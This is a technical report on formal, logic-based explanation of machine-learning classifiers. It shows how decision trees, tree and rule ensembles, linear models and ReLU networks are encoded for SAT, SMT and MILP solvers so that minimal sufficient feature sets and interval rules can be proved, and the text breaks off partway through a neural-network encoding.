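# Extracting minimal interval rules from a machine learning model with propositional logic and linear arithmetic

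## What the method does and the logic it uses

An interval rule is a guarantee that a trained classifier gives one particular prediction whenever certain inputs lie in certain ranges. For a small loan model, one such rule is "if income is between 6 and 10 and debt is between 0 and 4, approve". The model approves an applicant with income 6, debt 4 and no years of employment, and also one with income 9.37, debt 0.2 and eight years of employment. The rule leaves out employment because it cannot change the prediction when income and debt are within those ranges.

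To get such rules, researchers write the classifier as a logical formula built from linear inequalities and pass it to a solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. The solver checks whether any input fits the rule but receives a different prediction. If none does, the rule holds, and the researchers can then drop the conditions that are unnecessary for the proof and widen the remaining ranges.

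The better-known tools for explaining predictions give no such guarantee. LIME and SHAP score each feature's importance, and Anchors picks a set of features that seem to determine the prediction. All three treat the model as a black box and rely on sampling or approximation. Marques-Silva (2022) objects in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* that their output is often logically unsound, and mentions an explanation that fitted both an approved loan application and a declined one.

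### Classifiers, features and instances

A classifier is a function, usually written $\kappa$, that assigns each input one class from a finite list. An input has a value for every feature, taken from that feature's domain, the set of values it may take. Together the domains define the feature space $\mathbb{F}$, which contains every input the rule must hold for. An instance is the input whose prediction somebody wants explained.

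The loan model will serve as the running example. It has three features, income $x_1$, debt $x_2$ and years employed $x_3$, each with domain $[0, 10]$ in arbitrary units. It computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_3 - 6), \qquad s = h_1 + h_2 - 2$$

and approves the application if $s \ge 0$. This is a neural network in miniature, with $h_1$ and $h_2$ as its two hidden units. The instance is the applicant $(8, 3, 9)$. Here $h_1 = 5$ and $h_2 = 3$, so the score is $5 + 3 - 2 = 6$ and the model approves.

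A small example helps show what counts as a reason for such a prediction. Marques-Silva takes a classifier that decides whether an animal is a dolphin from four features: gills (yes or no), teeth (few or many), beak (yes or no) and length (3, 4 or 5). If the animal has gills, it is not a dolphin. Otherwise, if it has many teeth, it is a dolphin. Otherwise, if its length is 4, it is not a dolphin. Any remaining animal is a dolphin. The feature space has $2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 = 24$ inputs, few enough to list. The instance to be explained has no gills, few teeth, a beak and length 5, and the classifier predicts "dolphin".

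If we fix "no gills" and "length 5" and let the other two features vary, four of the 24 inputs remain, and the model classifies all four as dolphins. The premise (the "if" part of a rule) "no gills and length 5" is therefore sufficient, meaning that every input that meets it receives the same prediction. It is also minimal, because neither condition can be relaxed: allowing either gills or length 4 can change the prediction.

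In symbols, let $v$ be the instance, $c = \kappa(v)$ its prediction and $X$ a set of features. The values of $X$ are sufficient when

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}: \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c,$$

that is, when every input that agrees with the instance on $X$ gets class $c$. If this holds for $X$ and fails for every proper subset of $X$, then $X$ is a sufficient feature set. The second clause matters because the set of all features always passes the first, a point that *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) makes in its own statement of the definition. Minimal does not mean smallest, though. One instance can have several sufficient feature sets of different sizes, each with nothing to spare.

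An interval rule replaces each equation $x_i = v_i$ with a range $l_i \le x_i \le u_i$ that contains $v_i$.

### From listing inputs to solving formulas

Nobody can list the inputs of the loan model, since three real-valued features give infinitely many. A formula can describe them all at once.

Propositional logic builds formulas from atoms, which are statements that are either true or false, and combines them with the connectives "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$), "if … then" ($\rightarrow$) and "exactly when" ($\leftrightarrow$). An assignment gives each atom a truth value, which determines the truth value of the whole formula. A formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment makes it true. Logicians call such an assignment a "model" of the formula, but this report calls it a "solution" to avoid confusion with machine learning models.

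Linear arithmetic expresses the numerical constraints as inequalities between weighted sums of variables and constants, such as $2x + 3y \le 6$. The weights must be constants, so an inequality that multiplies two variables, such as $xy \le 6$, is not allowed.

Put a linear inequality wherever propositional logic would have an atom, and the result is quantifier-free linear real arithmetic. Deciding whether such a formula has a solution goes by the name SMT(LRA), short for satisfiability modulo theories with linear real arithmetic as the theory. Kolb, Teso and colleagues (2018), in *Learning SMT(LRA) Constraints using SMT Solvers*, illustrate it with a robot vacuum cleaner that must stay within 15 metres of its base unless it is in extended mode, and that needs enough battery for its distance:

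$$(\textit{extended} \,\vee\, \textit{distance} \le 15) \;\wedge\; (\textit{battery} - 0.01 \cdot \textit{distance} \ge 0.1)$$

The assignment *extended* = true, *battery* = 0.8, *distance* = 40.2 is a solution. The first bracket holds because *extended* is true, and the second because $0.8 - 0.402 = 0.398$. If the battery is at 0.2 and the distance is 12, the difference is 0.08, so the second bracket fails and the formula is false whatever the value of *extended*.

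This language is limited, but it can express decision trees, forests and networks like the loan model, because they all consist of linear pieces and comparisons that determine which piece applies. An encoding of the classifier is a formula that is true exactly when the classifier maps the given inputs to the given output.

"Quantifier-free" means that the formula contains no "for all" and no "there exists". Sufficiency is a "for all" claim about every input in the space, but an old technique in logic makes it possible to check sufficiency with a quantifier-free formula.

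### The test for sufficiency

A formula $\varphi$ entails a formula $\psi$, written $\varphi \models \psi$, when every assignment that makes $\varphi$ true also makes $\psi$ true. An assignment that makes $\varphi$ true and $\psi$ false is a solution of $\varphi \wedge \neg\psi$, so $\varphi$ entails $\psi$ exactly when $\varphi \wedge \neg\psi$ has no solution.

Let $E$ be a premise, $D$ the conditions that keep each feature in its domain, $M$ the encoding of the classifier, and $c$ the statement that the output is class $c$. The premise is sufficient for $c$ when $E \wedge D \wedge M \models c$, and therefore:

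$$E \text{ is sufficient for } c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad E \wedge D \wedge M \wedge \neg c \ \text{ has no solution.}$$

The whole method depends on this step, which turns a claim about infinitely many inputs into a search for a single input, which a solver can do. A result of "no solution" proves the rule, while any solution is a counterexample, a concrete input that meets the premise but gets another class.

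Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, use the test in this form and give an example small enough to run by hand. The classifier takes two integers $i_1$ and $i_2$ and outputs $o = 1$ or $o = 2$. Its encoding uses three auxiliary variables with values 0 or 1:

$$z_1 = 1 \leftrightarrow i_1 \le 0, \qquad z_2 = 1 \leftrightarrow i_2 \le 0, \qquad z_3 = 1 \leftrightarrow z_1 + z_2 \le 1,$$
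$$z_3 = 1 \rightarrow o = 1, \qquad z_3 = 0 \rightarrow o = 2.$$

In words, the output is 2 when both integers are zero or less, and 1 otherwise. The instance $(3, 2)$ gets class 1. To test the premise $i_1 = 3$, add $o \ne 1$ to the encoding and look for a solution:

1. Since $o \ne 1$, the variable $z_3$ cannot be 1, so $z_3 = 0$.
2. Then $z_1 + z_2$ exceeds 1, so both $z_1$ and $z_2$ are 1.
3. But $z_1 = 1$ requires $i_1 \le 0$, which contradicts $i_1 = 3$.

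No solution exists, so the first integer alone fixes the prediction. With an empty premise, the same search finds a solution, such as $i_1 = i_2 = 0$ and $o = 2$. The condition on $i_1$ therefore has to stay, and $\{i_1\}$ is a sufficient feature set, as is $\{i_2\}$ by symmetry.

The argument relies only on $i_1$ being above zero, not on its being exactly 3, so the premise $i_1 \ge 1$ also passes the test. The same theory handles ranges with a different $E$.

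A rule can pass the test without being informative if its premise contradicts the domain. For example, if the premise requires an income of 12, which is outside the loan model's domain, then $E \wedge D$ has no solution and the rule applies to no input. This cannot happen when the premise is true of an actual instance, because that instance satisfies $E$, $D$ and $M$ together. Ignatiev and colleagues use the same observation to skip a separate consistency check.

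### What the solvers accept

Three families of solver can run the test, and each accepts different formulas. A SAT solver handles only propositional logic, normally written as a conjunction of clauses, where each clause is an "or" of atoms and negated atoms. Standard procedures convert any propositional formula into that form by adding some extra atoms, but numerical conditions must first be translated into true-or-false atoms. Modern SAT solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables and tens of millions of clauses, according to Marques-Silva's 2022 overview. An SMT solver, such as Z3 or MathSAT, accepts linear inequalities directly as atoms and lets the connectives combine them freely. A MILP (mixed integer linear programming) solver minimises a linear quantity subject to a list of linear constraints that must all hold, over variables that may be real, integer or restricted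 to 0 and 1. It has no "or", so alternatives must be encoded with 0/1 variables, often through indicator constraints of the form "if this variable is 1, then this inequality holds".

The differences show up even in the loan model, where "not approved" means $s < 0$. An SMT solver accepts this strict inequality directly. The MILP language in Marques-Silva's definition has only $\le$ and $=$, so the natural approach is to minimize $s$ under the premise. If the minimum is negative, the input that gives it is a counterexample, and if it is zero or more, the rule is proved.

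All three problems are hard in the worst case. SAT and SMT(LRA) are NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the formula. Marques-Silva argues that this worst case is a poor guide to practice, and that people in machine learning too often take "NP-hard" to mean "hopeless".

### Where the idea comes from, and its many names

Interval rules with proofs predate the current literature on them. In the 1990s, Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* described validity interval analysis, which attaches an interval to the activation of each unit in a network. It shrinks the intervals by linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints), working forwards and backwards through the layers, until they stop changing or contradict each other. To verify a rule "if the input lies in this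 box, the class is $C$", Thrun added the condition that the output falls in the opposite class and looked for a contradiction, which is the test described above applied to a network with smooth S-shaped units. He generated rules by starting with a box containing only a single instance, for which the rule is trivially correct, and enlarging the box a little at a time.

The test case was a robot arm with five joints, mounted on a table that it could hit. A network had learned to predict the position of the arm's tip from the joint angles, and the rules had to separate safe configurations from unsafe ones. From one safe configuration, the procedure produced the rule that the arm is safe whenever the second joint angle is at most 90.5° and the third is at most 27.3°. It had removed eight of the ten original bounds, and the rule's coverage, the share of the input space that meets its premise,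 was 17.1%. Rules this general were common, but rules near the curved boundary between safe and unsafe configurations were necessarily small, so total coverage grew slowly. The first ten rules together covered 30.2% of the space on average, and ten thousand covered 84.4%.

Thrun's analysis could also fail to confirm a correct rule, as he pointed out, because it handled each layer of weights separately, which made the intervals looser than necessary. Any rule it did confirm was correct. A solver that receives the whole network as one formula will confirm any correct rule, given enough time.

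*Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) dates the current line of work to 2018 and 2019, when two groups arrived at the same kind of explanation from different starting points. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, started from prime implicants, a classical notion in the theory of Boolean functions. A prime implicant is a conjunction of conditions that entails a formula and stops doing so if any condition is removed. Their "PI-explanation" is a minimal part of the instance that makes all other features irrelevant to the decision. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, later renamed it a "sufficient reason" to group it with other kinds of reason they wanted to define.

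In *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems*, Liu and Lorini (2021) point out that being a prime implicant is a global property of the classifier, while an explanation must also be true of the instance being explained. In their example, a classifier admits anyone who passed the entrance exam and meets at least one of three other conditions: having applied before, a high grade average, or work experience. Admission therefore has three prime implicants, each pairing the exam with one of the other conditions. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but does not have high grades, so only two of the prime implicants are true of him and count as reasons for his admission.

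The other group, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, started from abduction, the search for hypotheses that would account for an observation. They treat the encoding of the classifier as the background theory, the prediction as the observation, and the instance's feature values as the available hypotheses. A minimal set of those values that entails the prediction is an "abductive explanation", or AXp. The approach of Shih, Choi and Darwiche first compiles the classifier into another representation. Ignatiev and colleagues objected to this on practical grounds: the result can be exponentially large, and the method applied only to Bayesian networks. Their own method requires only that the model can be written as constraints and that a solver can decide entailment. They tried it on neural networks with both MILP and SMT solvers.

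"PI-explanation", "sufficient reason" and "abductive explanation" all mean what this report calls a sufficient feature set, together with the values of its features. In a 2024 survey, Marques-Silva treats the two starting points, prime implicants and abduction, as equivalent, but prefers abduction because it extends more easily to non-Boolean features and outputs.

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2024) reintroduced ranges in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*. They argued that an exact value conveys little when the feature is a real number. For example, a reason that gives a patient's height as 1.825 m is less informative than one that puts it between 1.75 m and 1.84 m. They start from an abductive explanation and enlarge the set of allowed values for each of its features as far as they can without changing the prediction. They call the result an inflated abductive explanation, which for numerical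 features is the interval rule. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) uses the same name for ranges that an optimiser computes under constraints on the domain. The logic has hardly changed, and *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026), which deals with gradient-boosted trees, still describes the instance, the model and the prediction as formulas over linear real arithmetic.

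## Encoding decision trees and forests

Decision trees are among the easiest models to encode because they do no arithmetic on their inputs. Each test in an ordinary tree compares one feature with a constant, so propositional logic can express the whole tree. Encoding an ensemble of trees also requires expressing the sum of the trees' outputs.

The example here is a second loan model, made of three tiny trees over income $x_1$ and debt $x_2$, each with domain $[0, 10]$:

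| Tree | Test | Output if true | Output if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T_1$ | $x_1 \ge 5$ | $+2$ | $-1$ |
| $T_2$ | $x_2 \ge 4$ | $-1$ | $+1$ |
| $T_3$ | $x_1 \ge 7$ | $+1$ | $-0.5$ |

The model adds the three outputs and approves the application if the sum is positive. The instance is an applicant with income 8 and debt 6, who scores $2 - 1 + 1 = 2$ and gets approval.

### One variable per threshold

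In these trees, incomes of 7.2 and 9.9 give the same result on every test, because no test has a threshold between them. The trees' output depends only on which side of each threshold a feature's value lies, so one Boolean variable per distinct threshold is enough, however many trees use it. The loan ensemble needs three variables: $a_5$ for $x_1 \ge 5$, $a_7$ for $x_1 \ge 7$, and $b_4$ for $x_2 \ge 4$.

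The variables for one feature are not independent, since an income of at least 7 is also at least 5. The encoding has to include this as an ordering clause:

$$a_7 \rightarrow a_5, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \neg a_7 \vee a_5.$$

Without the clause, the solver could make $a_7$ true and $a_5$ false, which describes an applicant whose income is at least 7 but below 5. With a debt below 4, this impossible applicant would score $-1 + 1 + 1 = 1$ and get approval. The solver would then report a counterexample to the correct rule "if income is below 5, reject". A feature with $m$ thresholds needs only $m - 1$ ordering clauses, one for each pair of neighbouring thresholds, because implication is transitive.

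The $m$ thresholds cut the feature's domain into $m + 1$ intervals. Choosing one interval for each feature gives a cell, and the model's output is constant within each cell. For real-valued features, every assignment that satisfies the ordering clauses describes a cell that contains actual inputs, so the Boolean version loses nothing. (For whole-number features, two thresholds that fall between the same pair of whole numbers have to be merged first.)

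There are usually far more cells than variables. Ten features with seven thresholds each need 70 variables but produce $8^{10}$ cells, over a billion, so the method uses a solver instead of listing the cells. A real forest can be about this size. PyXAI is a software library for explaining tree models, and its documentation page *Sufficient Reasons* describes a forest of 100 trees, trained on 11 features of criminal defendants, that uses 70 Boolean variables in total.

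### Paths and their redundant conditions

A path from the root of a tree to a leaf is a conjunction of test results, and an input reaches the leaf exactly when it matches all of them. The general encoding gives each path its own variable and makes that variable equivalent to the conjunction. *A Model-Agnostic SAT-based Approach for Symbolic Explanation Enumeration* (2022) uses a shortcut for trees with two classes, 0 and 1. The tree outputs 1 exactly when the input follows none of the paths to a leaf labelled 0. The negation of each path is already a clause, so this condition is in the form that SAT solvers take.

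A small textbook tree that *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) analyses shows how this works. It sorts drawings into crosses and circles using two measurements, $x$ and $y$. Drawings with $y > 0.73$ get one class. Among the rest, those with $x > 0.64$ get that same class, and the others get the other class. Only one path leads to the other class, "$y \le 0.73$ and $x \le 0.64$", and negating it gives

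$$(y > 0.73) \vee (x > 0.64).$$

Either half of this clause is enough on its own. But a drawing with $y = 0.5$ and $x = 0.8$ follows the path "$y \le 0.73$ and $x > 0.64$", where the condition on $y$ is redundant because the class is the same for every $y$ once $x$ exceeds 0.64. The path includes the condition on $y$ only because the tree tests $y$ first.

Deeper trees can have more redundant conditions on a path. One example is the function that is true when at least one of $n$ yes/no features is "yes". In any tree for this function, the path for the all-"no" input must test every feature, because an untested feature could have been "yes". If the last answer on that path is "yes" instead, the path ends at a leaf with $n - 1$ "no" conditions and one "yes", and only the "yes" matters. This holds for any order of tests, so every tree for this function has a path with $n - 1$ redundant conditions.

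Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that explanation redundancy can be arbitrarily large even in trees of the smallest possible size, and that only a very restricted class of functions has trees without any. They also found it throughout their experiments, in trees from different learning algorithms, in published example trees and in trees optimised to be sparse. Polynomial-time algorithms can remove it and take negligible time in practice.

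A redundant path is still a correct rule, since everything that meets its conditions gets the same class. The objection is to the common view that a decision tree explains itself because anyone can read off the path. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) extend the objection in *No silver bullet* to decision lists and decision sets, which are made of if-then rules. They still see good reason to use such models, because solvers and dedicated algorithms can explain them efficiently.

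### Majority votes

A random forest trains its trees on different subsamples of the data and, in its classical form, predicts the class that most trees vote for. With three trees and two classes, *ASTERYX* (2022) spells the vote out as a formula, which simplifies to

$$y \leftrightarrow (y_1 \wedge y_2) \vee (y_1 \wedge y_3) \vee (y_2 \wedge y_3),$$

where $y_i$ is true when tree $i$ votes for class 1. This doesn't scale. With 100 trees, there are about $10^{29}$ ways to choose the 51 that make up a majority. Encodings therefore use a cardinality constraint, a condition on how many variables in a set are true, and there are compact translations of these into clauses.

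With more than two classes, let $p_{ij}$ be true when tree $i$ votes for class $j$. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) expresses "class $j$ wins" with one constraint for each rival class $k$, which is equivalent to

$$\sum_i p_{ij} - \sum_i p_{ik} \ge 1 - b_k.$$

The left side is the number of votes by which class $j$ leads class $k$. Counting the trees that do not vote for $k$, instead of subtracting those that do, turns the inequality into a cardinality constraint. The constant $b_k$ is 1 if class $j$ wins ties against $k$ and 0 otherwise. A wrong $b_k$ would make some proofs wrong, because the only counterexample may be an input on which the two classes tie.

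*On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) introduced a purely propositional encoding of this kind for forests. Earlier encodings of tree ensembles relied on SMT or MILP solvers. Explaining a forest is still hard in the worst case (see the section on running time).

The solver has to check all the trees together, because a premise can fix the forest's prediction without fixing every tree's vote. PyXAI's documentation gives an example with three trees and four yes/no features, all equal to 1 in the instance. If $x_1$ and $x_4$ stay at 1, the other two features can take four combinations. $T_1$ votes 0 in one of these and $T_3$ votes 0 in another, but at least two trees always vote 1. So $x_1$ and $x_4$ are sufficient for the prediction, which checking each tree separately would have missed.

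### Scores, and the rule for the loan ensemble

Other ensembles add up numbers instead of votes. Because each threshold variable counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, the loan ensemble's score is a linear sum:

$$s = -0.5 + 3a_5 - 2b_4 + 1.5a_7.$$

To test a premise for approval, the solver looks for an input with $s \le 0$. Doubling the coefficients makes them whole numbers, and writing $1 - \neg a$ for $a$ makes them all positive:

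$$6\,\neg a_5 + 4\,b_4 + 3\,\neg a_7 \ge 8.$$

This is a pseudo-Boolean constraint, a linear inequality with integer coefficients over true-or-false variables. A cardinality constraint is the special case where every coefficient is 1.

Suppose the premise is $x_1 \ge 5$. Then $\neg a_5$ is 0 and the left side is at most $4 + 3 = 7$, so the constraint has no solution and the premise is sufficient. If the premise fixes only the debt at 6, the solver can make $a_5$ and $a_7$ false, and the left side reaches 13; an applicant with no income is one counterexample. Income alone is therefore the sufficient feature set for this instance.

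With only six cells, a table of the scores can confirm the result:

| | $x_2 < 4$ | $x_2 \ge 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 < 5$ | $-0.5$ (reject) | $-2.5$ (reject) |
| $5 \le x_1 < 7$ | $2.5$ (approve) | $0.5$ (approve) |
| $x_1 \ge 7$ | $4$ (approve) | $2$ (approve) |

Approval depends only on whether $x_1 \ge 5$. $T_2$ changes the score, but neither $T_2$ nor $T_3$ ever changes the decision. The interval rule for the applicant $(8, 6)$ is therefore "if income is in $[5, 10]$, approve".

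The lower end of this range is exactly 5, with no rounding or search tolerance, because a tree ensemble's prediction can only change at a threshold. For the same reason, some ranges are half-open, such as the income range $[0, 5)$ in the matching rule for rejection.

The rule is also shorter than the paths behind the decision. The applicant's three paths together require $x_1 \ge 7$ and $x_2 \ge 4$, which holds on 18% of the input space, while the rule covers 50%. Dropping conditions is not enough to find the rule, because the premise $x_1 \ge 7$ is also sufficient and its only condition cannot be dropped. Lowering the bound from 7 to 5 takes a separate step, which a later section covers.

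The difference is much larger in real forests. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) includes measurements of two kinds of explanation from PyXAI. A "direct" explanation collects the conditions on all the paths that an instance follows, and a "sufficient" one keeps only a minimal part of them:

| Dataset | Conditions, direct | Conditions, sufficient | Coverage, direct | Coverage, sufficient |
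|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 107.51 | 18.80 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| census | 241.58 | 10.80 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| compas | 146.55 | 33.15 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| cars | 20.95 | 4.85 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

I would not rely on the exact values.

*Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles* (Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2026) leaves PyXAI out of its own comparison because of documented defects in PyXAI's implementation. Still, a drop from 242 conditions to 11 is too large for small errors to explain.

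### One encoding for every kind of tree ensemble

Majority votes and added scores look like different problems, but a single encoding can handle both. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025), in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)*, give every path $l$ a class and a weight $w_l$. An input follows one path in each tree, each class collects the weights of the paths that belong to it, and the class with the largest total wins. This covers three types of model:

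- In a forest with majority voting, every weight is 1.
- In a forest with weighted voting, as in the scikit-learn library, the weight comes from the class probabilities at the leaf.
- In boosted trees, where training adds trees one after another to correct the errors so far, each tree belongs to one class in advance and its leaves hold that class's scores.

Propositional encodings already existed for majority-vote forests and boosted trees, but Izza and colleagues knew of none for weighted voting. They also show how to turn a majority-vote forest into boosted trees. For each class that a tree can predict, they copy the tree and give weight 1 to the paths that predict this class and weight 0 to the others. The result is only polynomially larger than the original forest.

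The encoding itself takes five steps:

1. For each feature, collect the thresholds from all the trees and sort them, which gives the intervals.
2. Create a Boolean variable for each test $x_i < d$.
3. Create a variable $R_l$ for each path and make it equivalent to the conjunction of the path's test results.
4. Write each class's total as the sum of $w_l R_l$ over the paths of that class.
5. For the predicted class $c$ and each rival $c'$, maximise the rival's lead over the inputs that meet the premise:

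$$S_{c,c'} = \sum_{l \,\in\, c'} w_l R_l \;-\; \sum_{l \,\in\, c} w_l R_l.$$

The last step is a MaxSAT problem, an extension of SAT in which a solution must satisfy every hard clause and maximise the total weight of the soft clauses it satisfies. Here the path definitions are hard clauses and the weighted path variables are soft clauses. The premise is sufficient if every rival's maximum lead is negative, but if any rival's lead can be positive, the solver has found a counterexample.

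For the loan ensemble, "reject" can be treated as a rival class whose total is always 0. Under the premise $x_1 \ge 5$, its lead over "approve" is at most $-0.5$, reached at incomes from 5 up to 7 and debts of 4 or more, so approval is certain.

Izza and colleagues point out that the test needs only the sign of the maximum, not its exact value. The solver therefore doesn't have to prove the optimum.

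### Rule ensembles and the cost of optimising

Hu and colleagues use this to replace the optimisation with a yes/no question about whether a given rival class can tie or win. They write the question as a pseudo-Boolean constraint and give it to an ordinary SAT solver. A model with $K$ classes needs at most $K - 1$ such questions for each premise.

A rule ensemble is a list of if-then rules, each of which adds a weight to a class when its conditions hold, plus a default rule that always applies. Threshold variables work as before, and each distinct set of conditions gets one variable. The encoding can leave out the requirement that exactly one leaf per tree is active, since any number of rules can apply at once.

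Their example classifies iris flowers into three species. With weights rounded to two decimals, the model is:

| Condition | setosa | versicolor | virginica |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | $-0.31$ | $-0.30$ | $-0.38$ |
| petal length $\le 2.45$ | $+0.38$ | $-0.21$ | |
| petal length $> 2.45$ | $-0.20$ | | |
| petal width $> 1.75$ | | | $+0.66$ (two rules) |
| petal length $> 5.05$ and sepal width $> 2.75$ | | $-0.20$ | |

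The instance has petal length 1.4 and petal width 0.2. Setosa wins with $0.07$, ahead of virginica with $-0.38$ and versicolor with $-0.51$. Let $p$ stand for "petal length $\le 2.45$" and $w$ for "petal width $> 1.75$". Virginica at least draws level with setosa when

$$66\,w - 38\,p + 20\,\neg p \ge 7.$$

Hu and colleagues give petal length alone as a sufficient feature set for this model, but it is not sufficient under their own weights. Fixing petal length at 1.4 makes $p$ true, and the constraint then has a solution with $w$ true. A flower with petal length 1.4 and petal width 2 scores $0.28$ for virginica and $0.07$ for setosa. The unrounded weights give the same result. Sufficiency covers every input in the feature space, including unlikely ones like this flower, so the correct set contains both petal length and petal width. The error is in an illustration and does not affect the method,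 which would have found this counterexample.

Pseudo-Boolean constraints need integer coefficients, and large integers produce very large formulas. Hu and colleagues therefore round the weights to one or two decimals and multiply them up to whole numbers. They compared the approaches on 21 tabular datasets, explaining up to 200 instances from each, and on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, where they explained 100 instances per model. They trained the tree ensembles with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, and the rule ensembles with a similar program called Boomer. The times are for one sufficient feature set, without any widening into intervals:

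| Model | Method | Weights | Mean time, tabular (s) | Mean time, MNIST (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | MaxSAT | full | 0.72 | 3,773 |
| Rules | MaxSAT | full | 0.09 | 3,286 |
| Rules | pseudo-Boolean | 2 decimals | 0.02 | 1,064 |
| Rules | pseudo-Boolean | 1 decimal | 0.01 | 24 |
| Trees | pseudo-Boolean | 1 decimal | not reported | 144 |

On the tabular data, the rule ensembles averaged 130 rules, compared with 401 paths for the tree ensembles, and were almost as accurate on test data (0.931 against 0.933). Even with the same MaxSAT method, switching from trees to rules made computing explanations about eight times faster.

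Switching from tree ensembles to rule ensembles mattered much less on MNIST. The rule ensembles had 14,823 to 19,827 rules, more than the 10,145 to 14,587 paths of the tree ensembles, and with MaxSAT they reduced the running time by only 13%. Most of the speed-up came from the pseudo-Boolean constraints and the rounding, which also sped up the tree ensembles. With rounding to one decimal, the tree ensembles took 144 seconds on average, and their test accuracy changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. The rule ensembles took only 24 seconds but lost 2.3 to 4.9 points of accuracy.

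Rules had a clearer advantage at two decimals, where they lost no accuracy and the solver finished at least 91 of the 100 instances for each rule model. The solver finished 21 or fewer instances for six of the seven tree ensembles within the 7,200-second time limit.

Rounding also means that the solver's guarantee applies to the rounded model, which may classify an input differently from the original when two classes nearly tie. Similar test accuracy does not rule this out, because a sufficient premise must hold for every input in the domain, not just those in the test set. The simplest remedy is to deploy the rounded model, since that is the one the solver checked.

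## Encoding linear models and neural networks

Linear models and neural networks add up weighted features before comparing anything with a threshold, so whether an income is high enough may depend on the debt. One Boolean variable per threshold was enough for trees but cannot describe these models, so their encodings need real-valued variables and linear inequalities.

### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the features and picks one class if the result is zero or more and the other class if it is negative. Linear support vector machines have this form. So does logistic regression with a cut-off of 0.5, since its probability $1/(1+e^{-f})$ is at least 0.5 exactly when the weighted sum $f$ is at least 0. The encoding is a single inequality:

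$$w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b \ge 0.$$

The premise, the domain and the negated class are then all linear constraints joined by "and", so the sufficiency test is a linear program, which a solver can handle in polynomial time. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* concludes that finding a sufficient feature set for a linear support vector machine also takes polynomial time.

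Suppose a linear loan model computes $f = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3 - 4$ from income, debt and years employed, each between 0 and 10, and approves applicants when $f$ is positive. The applicant $(8, 3, 9)$ scores 13.5 and is approved. To test whether the premise "income is 8" is sufficient for approval, we minimise $f$ over the other two features. The minimum is $f = 16 - 10 + 0 - 4 = 2$, at a debt of 10 and no years employed. The model still approves, so income alone is sufficient. If we instead fix debt and years employed and let income vary, $f$ can fall to $-3 + 4.5 - 4 = -2.5$ and the model would reject the applicant, so every sufficient set must include income.

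This example did not need a solver, because each free feature can be set to the worse end of its range independently of the others. If the domain also contained a condition that links features, such as "debt is at most twice income", those values might violate it together, and a linear programming solver would have to find the minimum.

### A network as a collection of linear pieces

The networks in this literature mostly use rectified linear units (ReLUs). Such a unit computes a weighted sum $g$ of its inputs, called the pre-activation, and outputs $\max(0, g)$. The unit is "on" when $g$ is positive and "off" when $g$ is negative. The running example, with $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, $h_2 = \max(0, x_3 - 6)$ and $s = h_1 + h_2 - 2$, has two such units and therefore four on/off patterns:

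| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | $-2$ |
| on | off | $x_1 - x_2 - 2$ |
| off | on | $x_3 - 8$ |
| on | on | $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 8$ |

Within each pattern the network is a linear classifier. A network with $N$ units has up to $2^N$ patterns, though usually not all of them can occur. *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (Fang and Serra, 2026) shows a network with two inputs and one layer of five units that has 12 of the 32 conceivable patterns. No choice of weights could give it more than 16.

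An encoding lets the solver choose the activation pattern while it searches for a counterexample. The encoding has separate constraints for each unit, and in a deeper network the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next.

### Three ways to write a ReLU

An SMT solver accepts "or", so it can take the definition of the unit almost literally. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, use an if-then-else term, which amounts to a disjunction of the two cases:

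$$(x_1 - x_2 \ge 0 \,\wedge\, h_1 = x_1 - x_2) \;\vee\; (x_1 - x_2 < 0 \,\wedge\, h_1 = 0)$$
$$(x_3 - 6 \ge 0 \,\wedge\, h_2 = x_3 - 6) \;\vee\; (x_3 - 6 < 0 \,\wedge\, h_2 = 0)$$

This is enough to prove the rule "if income is between 6 and 10 and debt is between 0 and 4, approve". We add the premise and the negated class, $h_1 + h_2 - 2 < 0$. Under the premise, $x_1 - x_2$ is at least 2, so the first unit cannot be off and $h_1 \ge 2$. The second unit has $h_2 \ge 0$ in both of its cases. The score is therefore at least 0, which contradicts the negated class, so the rule has no counterexample.

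A MILP solver has no "or". Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, get around this by splitting the pre-activation into a positive part, which is the unit's output, and a negative part, held in a slack variable $t$:

$$x_1 - x_2 = h_1 - t_1, \qquad x_3 - 6 = h_2 - t_2, \qquad h_1, h_2, t_1, t_2 \ge 0.$$

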